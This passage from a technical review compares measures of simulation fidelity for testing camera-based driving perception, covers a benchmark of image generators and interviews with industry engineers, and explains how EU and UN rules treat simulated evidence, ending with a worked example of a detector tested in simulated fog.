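Lambertenghi and Stocco got better results with a measure limited to vehicles. They trained a segmentation model on task-relevant classes and compared its vehicle labels before and after translation. The correlation with YOLOv3's departure was between 0.15 and 0.57, in the right direction for all six sets. It fell to between −0.09 and 0.26 when they compared all four classes, including road and sky. Some general image measures may still be useful for other detectors, as LPIPS and FID seemed to be in Lindström and colleagues' tests on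 neural reconstructions.

### Similar outputs

A tester can instead compare what the detector outputs on the real and simulated images. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, pair each real object with its simulated copy. For each of the two, they take the highest IoU between any predicted box and the object's ground-truth box. They then average the differences over all N pairs:

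IPD = (1/N) Σ |IoU_real − IoU_simulated|

They used this to choose between rendering rocks on lunar terrain with a general-purpose model of how surfaces reflect light and with the Hapke model, which planetary scientists apply to the Moon. With a YOLOv5 trained on real photographs, the difference from reality was 0.23 for the general-purpose model and 0.32 for the Hapke model. Even 0.23 is large, because a drop of that size turns a box with an IoU of 0.70 into a miss at a threshold of 0.5.

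The choice of detector affected the result here too. Detectors trained on either kind of rendering showed differences of only 0.03 and 0.05 between the two, so they would have given little help in choosing one.

The measure ignores false alarms and confidence scores, and it requires matching objects between the real and simulated images. In the lunar images, some rocks were hidden in a wall's shadow in the photographs but visible in the simulation, so Chen and Negrut needed an alignment program to work out which rocks corresponded.

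### Comparison without paired scenes

Copying a real scene exactly is expensive, and Elmquist and colleagues designed their earlier method, performance contextualization, to avoid it. It compares objects in similar surroundings, wherever they occur:

1. Take one cone from the real images and cut out a patch of 120 × 120 pixels centred on it.
2. Find all other cones, real and simulated, whose patches have ground-truth boxes in nearly the same places. Two patches are similar if the area their boxes share is at least 80% of the area they cover together.
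3. Collect the detector's IoU for every real cone in the group, and separately for every simulated one.
4. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, which is the average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one to obtain the other.
5. Repeat this for every real cone and average the results.

If the real cones in a group have IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the simulated ones 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the distance is 0.1. The distance ignores which cone has which IoU, so it cannot show whether the detector fails on the same cones in both cases, but it is less sensitive to chance. Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same drive repeatedly with the camera moved by about a centimetre and turned by about a degree. Comparing cones pair by pair gave a larger difference between these nearly identical simulations than comparing groups did. A pairwise measure therefore counts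 some of the detector's own instability as a fault of the simulator.

The method also measures overlap, the share of real cones with at least one simulated counterpart. In the laboratory, where the simulation copied the real drive, this was about 50%, compared with about 60% between two batches of images of the same kind. Between the laboratory and a simulated hallway, the overlap for green cones was below 20%. Cones in more complicated arrangements were the least likely to have a counterpart, so a small distance mainly reflects simple situations. Similarity depends only on the boxes, so a cone in deep shadow can end up in the same group as one in bright light.

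### Internal features

A network computes many layers of intermediate values between the image and the output. Cheng and colleagues call a simulated image faithful at this level if the values in chosen layers are close to those for a real image. Close agreement suggests that the model processes both images in the same way, but it does not guarantee the same output. The comparison includes every feature in those layers, and many of them may not influence the decision. A good match in a detector's features for trees and buildings can outweigh a mismatch in the few features that determine whether it reports a pedestrian.

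### Agreement on safety-relevant errors

Safety-aware fidelity compares a detector's results on simulated and real images, ignoring differences that don't affect safety. Cheng and colleagues start from a description of the scenario, for example one near car, one distant car and rain. They record which cars the detector found, then keep only the results that affect safety, which for an automatic emergency brake might be the result for the near car alone. The simulated image is faithful if the remaining results match those for a real image of the scenario. If the detector misses both cars in reality but only the distant one in simulation, the simulated image is not faithful, because testing on it would not reveal that the detector can miss the near car.

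One KITTI photograph contains six cars large enough to count as relevant. The detector found four and missed two on the left. In the simulated version it found both, so a simulated test would have hidden two real failures. It also missed a car it had found in the photograph. If its results for the other three cars were the same in both images, it found four of the six cars in the photograph and five in the simulation. Its recall would then differ by only one car in six, even though its results differed for three.

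Cheng and colleagues measure fidelity over a dataset by adding up these inconsistencies. They restyled 90 KITTI photographs in three ways, one of which imitated the look of CARLA. They then calibrated each generator by trying all 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness, with each setting varied from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1. The table shows the results for the CARLA style.

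| Detector | Best contrast, brightness, sharpness | Inconsistencies, best setting | Inconsistencies, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 | 123 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 | 244 |
| SSD300 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 | 130 |

Each detector had a different best setting, so a simulator calibrated for one may be poorly calibrated for another. For SSD300, the best setting also differed from the one that gave the closest agreement on all objects, relevant or not. Across the three styles and three detectors, the best setting had 3% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst.

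These gains are weak evidence that calibration works. Cheng and colleagues chose and scored the settings on the same 90 images, so the best of 125 settings will look good partly by chance. They also compared the best setting with the worst and gave no figure for the unadjusted images. They treated small objects as irrelevant, which they admit is a crude substitute for a safety analysis, and did not count false alarms on empty road.

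The method also requires close control over the scene. DALL-E 3, an image generator, drew scenes from written descriptions of the photographs, but the number and position of the vehicles could not be fixed. The comparison therefore had to use the overall rate of missed nearby objects.

### Agreement on the evidence used

A model can give the right output for the wrong reason. For example, a steering model might output the same angle for a photograph and its simulated copy, but rely on the lane markings in the photograph and on a streak in the sky in the copy. A test that faded the lane markings would then give different results in simulation and in reality.

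Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, proposed decisive-feature fidelity to detect such cases. It compares the parts of the two images on which the model's output depends. A later benchmark by the same group, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), calculates it as follows:

1. Reduce the model's output to one number s, such as the steering angle or the average probability that a pixel is drivable road.
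2. Set a target that differs from s by 0.1.
3. Change the pixels in 60 to 80 small steps that move s towards the target while keeping the change small and smooth. The program minimises (s − target)² + w × (average pixel change) + λ × (roughness). The weight λ is fixed, while w rises halfway through the search from 0.1 to 0.5 for steering and 0.3 for the segmentation outputs, so the later steps penalise large changes more strongly.
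4. Among the versions that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keep the one that differs least from the original image.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, and average these amounts over a grid of 16 × 16 cells. The result is a map of where small changes affect the output most.
6. Do the same for the simulated image, and average the squared differences between the two maps over the 256 cells.

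A distance of zero means the maps are identical. A second version averages the map within each class, such as road, sky or pole, to make a large distance easier to interpret. In the benchmark, poles, traffic lights, terrain and vegetation had less influence in the simulated images than in the real ones.

*Quantifying Fidelity* used a slightly different procedure, which looks for the smallest region whose replacement would change the output. On one of its Virtual KITTI images, adjusting the generator to match the drivable-area output reduced the output error by 74% but increased the distance between the maps by 16%, so the outputs became more similar while the evidence behind them became less similar.

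### The benchmark of ten generators

For the benchmark, Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion-based generators to redraw KITTI scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI 2. One was a baseline, and the other nine had additional training goals. Three rewarded similar outputs, three rewarded similar maps, and three also rewarded similar maps by class. The test used 96 pairs of real and generated images from three scenes. It used three model outputs: the angle from a steering model, and the drivable area and lane lines from the segmentation network YOLOP.

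If similar outputs implied similar evidence, the correlation between output agreement and map distance would be strongly negative. The table shows Spearman's correlation for the 96 pairs and for 60 pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data.

| Model output | 96 pairs | 95% interval | 60 pairs from new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
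| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

The correlations were weak, and for steering the sign was the opposite of what one would expect. Perceptual similarity (LPIPS) and similarity of internal features did no better, with correlations of at most 0.22 in either direction. The clearest exception was a correlation of −0.41 between structural similarity and map distance for drivable area on the new scenes. In 14.8% of all cases, the image and output looked good while the maps differed strongly, compared with the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated.

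The generated images were often poor copies, which limits what can be concluded from these correlations. Average output agreement, on scales where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Three of the ten generators, all tuned for the steering model, failed visibly. Excluding them did not produce a strong link between outputs and evidence, but the benchmark is still of little use for judging simulators whose outputs already match reality closely.

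The training goals brought no measurable benefit either. None of the nine tuned generators had significantly smaller map distances than the baseline, although a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed with only 96 pairs. *Quantifying Fidelity* had reported an improvement for all three outputs on 425 held-out pairs, though for lane lines it was only 0.008, compared with a distance of about 0.7 for one example pair. The benchmark differed from that study in its test pairs, its way of making the maps, and its tuning, which retrained much of the generator rather than adjusting its settings. It is unclear which difference removed the benefit.

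These results do not settle the question for box detectors. A steering angle is one number, but a detector outputs a varying list of objects, and each may depend on different parts of the image. A tester would need an attention map for every box and a rule for handling objects detected in only one of the two images. *Quantifying Fidelity* leaves detection to future work. Lambertenghi and Stocco did make attention maps for YOLOv3, but compared them with vehicle outlines rather than with each other. The attention errors on all six sets of translated images differed significantly from those on real photographs.

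### Are the maps reliable?

Explanation maps are noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The low correlations could therefore come from errors in the maps, even if the model uses the same evidence whenever its outputs agree. Safaei and colleagues ran several controls to address this.

In the most direct experiment, they retrained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch added in the top-left corner. One copy learned to read the steering angle from the patch's brightness, and the other learned to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch's brightness to match the original model's prediction, so that both copies' outputs agreed equally well with the original's. However, the map distance from the original model was 2.1 times as large for the copy that relied on the patch.

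That copy's map had 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would predict. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so it received only about 17% of the total weight, even though the copy's predictions followed it almost perfectly. The maps can thus detect a large change in evidence but locate it only roughly. A similar control for the segmentation outputs did not work.

Other controls tested whether the maps depend on the model and on chance. Replacing the steering model's learned weights with random ones produced a map that still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original, so part of the map reflects the image regardless of what the model has learned. Restarting the search from slightly altered images gave similar maps, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, but this test covered only six frames.

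The most serious problem appeared when Safaei and colleagues made the maps by a second method, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The map distances from the two methods had a correlation of 0.87 for drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The link between outputs and evidence was weak with either method, but for steering and lane lines it is unclear which of the two distances is right, if either is. The drivable area results therefore best support the claim that similar outputs can rest on different evidence. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the measure to pick out suspicious scenes for human review, not to rank individual generators.

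### Where to set the limit

Every measure in this section gives a distance, and someone has to decide how large a distance is acceptable. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei et al.) sets the limit so that 90% or 95% of the simulated images in a calibration set would pass. An image that passes is then no worse than usual for that simulator, but the simulator itself could be poor. The paper also suggests a better limit, the 95th percentile of the distances between matched real images. A simulated image would then pass if its distance from a photograph were within the normal range for two photographs of the same scene.

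Either limit requires a real counterpart for each simulated image, but robustness tests often change the scene on purpose. Once the tester adds fog or moves a pedestrian, the original photograph is no longer the right reference, and the model should respond differently. Safaei and colleagues suggest checking whether the evidence the model relies on stays within an acceptable range as the condition changes. This check can show when the model starts to rely on something else, but testers need photographs taken in real fog to know whether the same change would happen on the road.

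## What engineers report and what regulators require

None of the fidelity measures has an agreed limit, so companies that build automated vehicles have to decide for themselves how far to rely on a simulated test. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test these vehicles, each at a different company.

### Interviews at nine companies

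The nine participants work in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and have between 2 and 12 years of experience with automated driving. Six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees, and one has at most ten. The researchers already knew seven of the participants or had met them in earlier industry projects. They found the other two by approaching relevant companies, and recruited nobody through their calls on LinkedIn and X. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered how whole driving systems are tested, of which the object detector is one part.

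Participants considered perception, the part that includes the detector, particularly hard to test. A simulator good enough for testing the planner may be unsuitable for testing the detector. A planner typically receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds, so a simulated car can be a plain block as long as it moves correctly. A detector receives the image, so any change to the pixels can change its output. Two participants named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. Errors in perception also carry over to planning and control.

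The companies mostly deal with this by using simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous ones, test tracks for real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads for situations that the simulator may not represent well. When sensor effects are central to the question, they test physically. Participants also discussed Gaussian splatting as a way to get more realistic images, but said it still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. No participant reported an established method for deciding when a simulated scenario is realistic enough.

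The detector in the car may also differ from the one in the simulated test. One participant explained that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the vehicle's computer. A robustness score for the development version may not apply to the version in the car, so companies repeat simulated tests after the conversion.

Participants decide when they have tested enough using requirements set in advance, scenario coverage, mileage targets, comparisons with human drivers and their own experience. Two said that time and resources also limit how much they test. Song and colleagues found no single criterion that all companies share, and one participant said it is still difficult to decide what is "safe enough".

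Song and colleagues relied on interviews and did not observe any tests or inspect the results, so their study can show which problems experienced people recognise and how they explain their choices, but not how large the reality gap is or whether the remedies work. The interviews are also weak evidence of how common a problem is. A problem that affects one company in five would be missing from a random sample of nine companies 13% of the time, and this sample was not random. The later interviews produced few new themes, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that they had covered the main ones, but people from the same professional network may simply hold similar views.

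### A mapping of 235 studies

For their literature survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database and found 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards. They kept 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in testing automated driving. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it.

Of the studies, 222 (94%) included some form of validation or measurement, but this count includes procedures such as comparing image quality or asking people how realistic a scene looks. Only 132 (56%) compared simulation with reality directly or in matched cases. Improving a simulator also doesn't show that the remaining gap between simulation and reality is acceptable.

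Perception was the most common focus, and 84 studies focused on it alone. Forty studies tested a camera perception system, including 15 with a YOLO detector, 12 with another object detector and 7 with a segmentation model.

Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used metrics from more than one family, and three used all four. Since 107 studies reported perception metrics, at least 46 of them used only perception metrics. These studies may show that a detector's AP differs between simulated and real images, but not whether the difference changes how the car drives. Even a study that reports both AP and collisions may not test whether one affects the other. Better images may not change the driving at all, while a small timing error can change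 the result of a test where the car barely brakes in time.

The real-world references were often recordings. The reference used real perception in 112 studies, simulated perception in 21 and no perception in 88, with a few mixed cases. Of the 184 studies whose own method included perception, 73 took the reference from an existing real dataset, which was the most common source. Recordings cover only the conditions that someone recorded, and they cannot replace a closed-loop test.

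Only three of the 235 studies used a chamber with artificial rain, fog or spray. Most of the studies (188) reported no public code, data or other material, which makes their results hard to check.

These counts describe published research and exclude unpublished industrial work. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies, and related studies may share methods or data. In the main round of selection, the reviewers divided the publications among themselves, so some decisions depended on one person's judgement.

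Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend benchmarks with paired simulated and physical runs that report how often a system passes both, fails both, or passes only one. Rules on simulated evidence should above all guard against systems that pass in simulation but fail in reality.

### The EU and UN rules

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's intended use. In one test, a pedestrian crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, the car must not brake hard for a harmless object such as a small branch. A detector can therefore cause a failure by missing an object or by raising a false alarm.

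The manufacturer must also demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception in adverse environmental conditions, but the regulation gives no figure for what is adequate. If the vehicle may operate in a condition that nobody tested physically, the manufacturer has to convince the authority that the vehicle remains safely controlled, which is probably where simulated fog would be most useful.

The simulator needs its own credibility assessment before its results count. The manufacturer documents the simulator in a "simulation handbook", which the authority reviews and may check with physical tests. The depth of the assessment depends on how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system and how badly an error could hurt someone. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex containing these rules in March, so a manufacturer applying now needs the current wording as well as the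 2022 text.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has published guidelines for assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. UN rules for driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, already include an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

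Binding UN rules for fully automated driving are close. A UNECE working party approved a draft in January 2026. The draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance limit, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria, and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

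The forum held two votes because two international agreements cover vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. In *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP article in The Korea Herald, the working party's secretary expects them to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gives a date roughly one month after adoption. The January date is probably more reliable because it comes from a named official. If it is right, the rules are adopted but not yet in force in late 2026.

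The technical details are also still developing. The version for the 1998 agreement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world tests, and monitoring after the vehicle is on sale. A guidance document, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains the rules with examples and covers the credibility of simulation. Its drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026.

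### A detector tested in simulated fog

The table shows how a manufacturer could meet the main requirements of the EU's 2022 text when using simulated fog as evidence that a detector finds pedestrians.

| Requirement | Possible evidence for simulated fog |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose and scope | Daytime fog with a visibility of 100 to 300 metres, one camera model, pedestrians up to 60 metres away |
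| Assumptions and limitations | The fog is equally thick everywhere, and the traffic is that of a clear day |
| Traceable data and software | The recordings used for validation, and the simulator version behind each score |
| Sensitivity analysis | The change in recall when fog density, fog colour and estimated distances vary slightly |
| Validation against reality | Recall in real fog of measured density and in simulated fog over the same scenes |
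| Uncertainty | Errors in measured visibility, a range for the attenuation coefficient, and the difference between two fog models |
| Competent staff | Training records for the people who validate and use the simulator |

The regulation lists detection rate (recall), time to collision and the start of braking among the possible metrics for validation, and the manufacturer chooses which to use. If it chooses only recall, the comparison will not show whether the simulation produces too few false alarms or unrealistically tight boxes. Including the start of braking would help to show whether a late detection affects the car.

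Suppose the manufacturer records 200 pedestrians in real fog and makes a simulated copy of each scene. The detector finds 178 of them in both versions, 8 only in simulated fog and 2 only in real fog. Its recall is 0.93 in simulated fog and 0.90 in real fog, so the simulation is too easy by 3 percentage points. If the 200 cases are independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 6 points.

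The manufacturer must justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results, but the regulation sets no numerical limit. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang and colleagues accepted simulated scores within 30% of the real ones. By that standard, a simulation would pass even if the detector found 93% of pedestrians in simulated fog and only 72% in real fog. That gap may be acceptable for an early comparison of two detectors, but it is hardly acceptable for deciding whether a car can drive among pedestrians.

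The required level of performance is also not fixed. Suppose the manufacturer sets a minimum recall of 0.90, and a larger simulated test gives 0.94. Subtracting the average error of 3 points leaves 0.91, which passes. Subtracting 6 points, to allow for uncertainty, leaves 0.88, which fails. The regulation requires safety margins that reflect the uncertainty in the simulated results but does not specify how to calculate them, so the authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's choice is reasonable.

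Another judgement is how far to trust the simulator in conditions the validation didn't cover. Good agreement at visibilities of 100 and 200 metres supports using the simulator at 150 metres. It is much weaker evidence for fog at night, or for a pedestrian 60 metres away if the fog chamber was only 30 metres long. The EU text requires validation scenarios to be broad enough that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, which is difficult to prove without more real measurements.

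Some virtual assessments leave out the detector. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, allows idealised perception within its specified procedure. A result obtained with idealised perception cannot show whether the car would detect a pedestrian in fog.

Mutual recognition makes the missing thresholds more important. Once the UN rules apply, a vehicle approved in one country that uses the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. If one authority accepts a wider gap between simulated and real fog than another would, its decision also affects pedestrians in the stricter authority's country.
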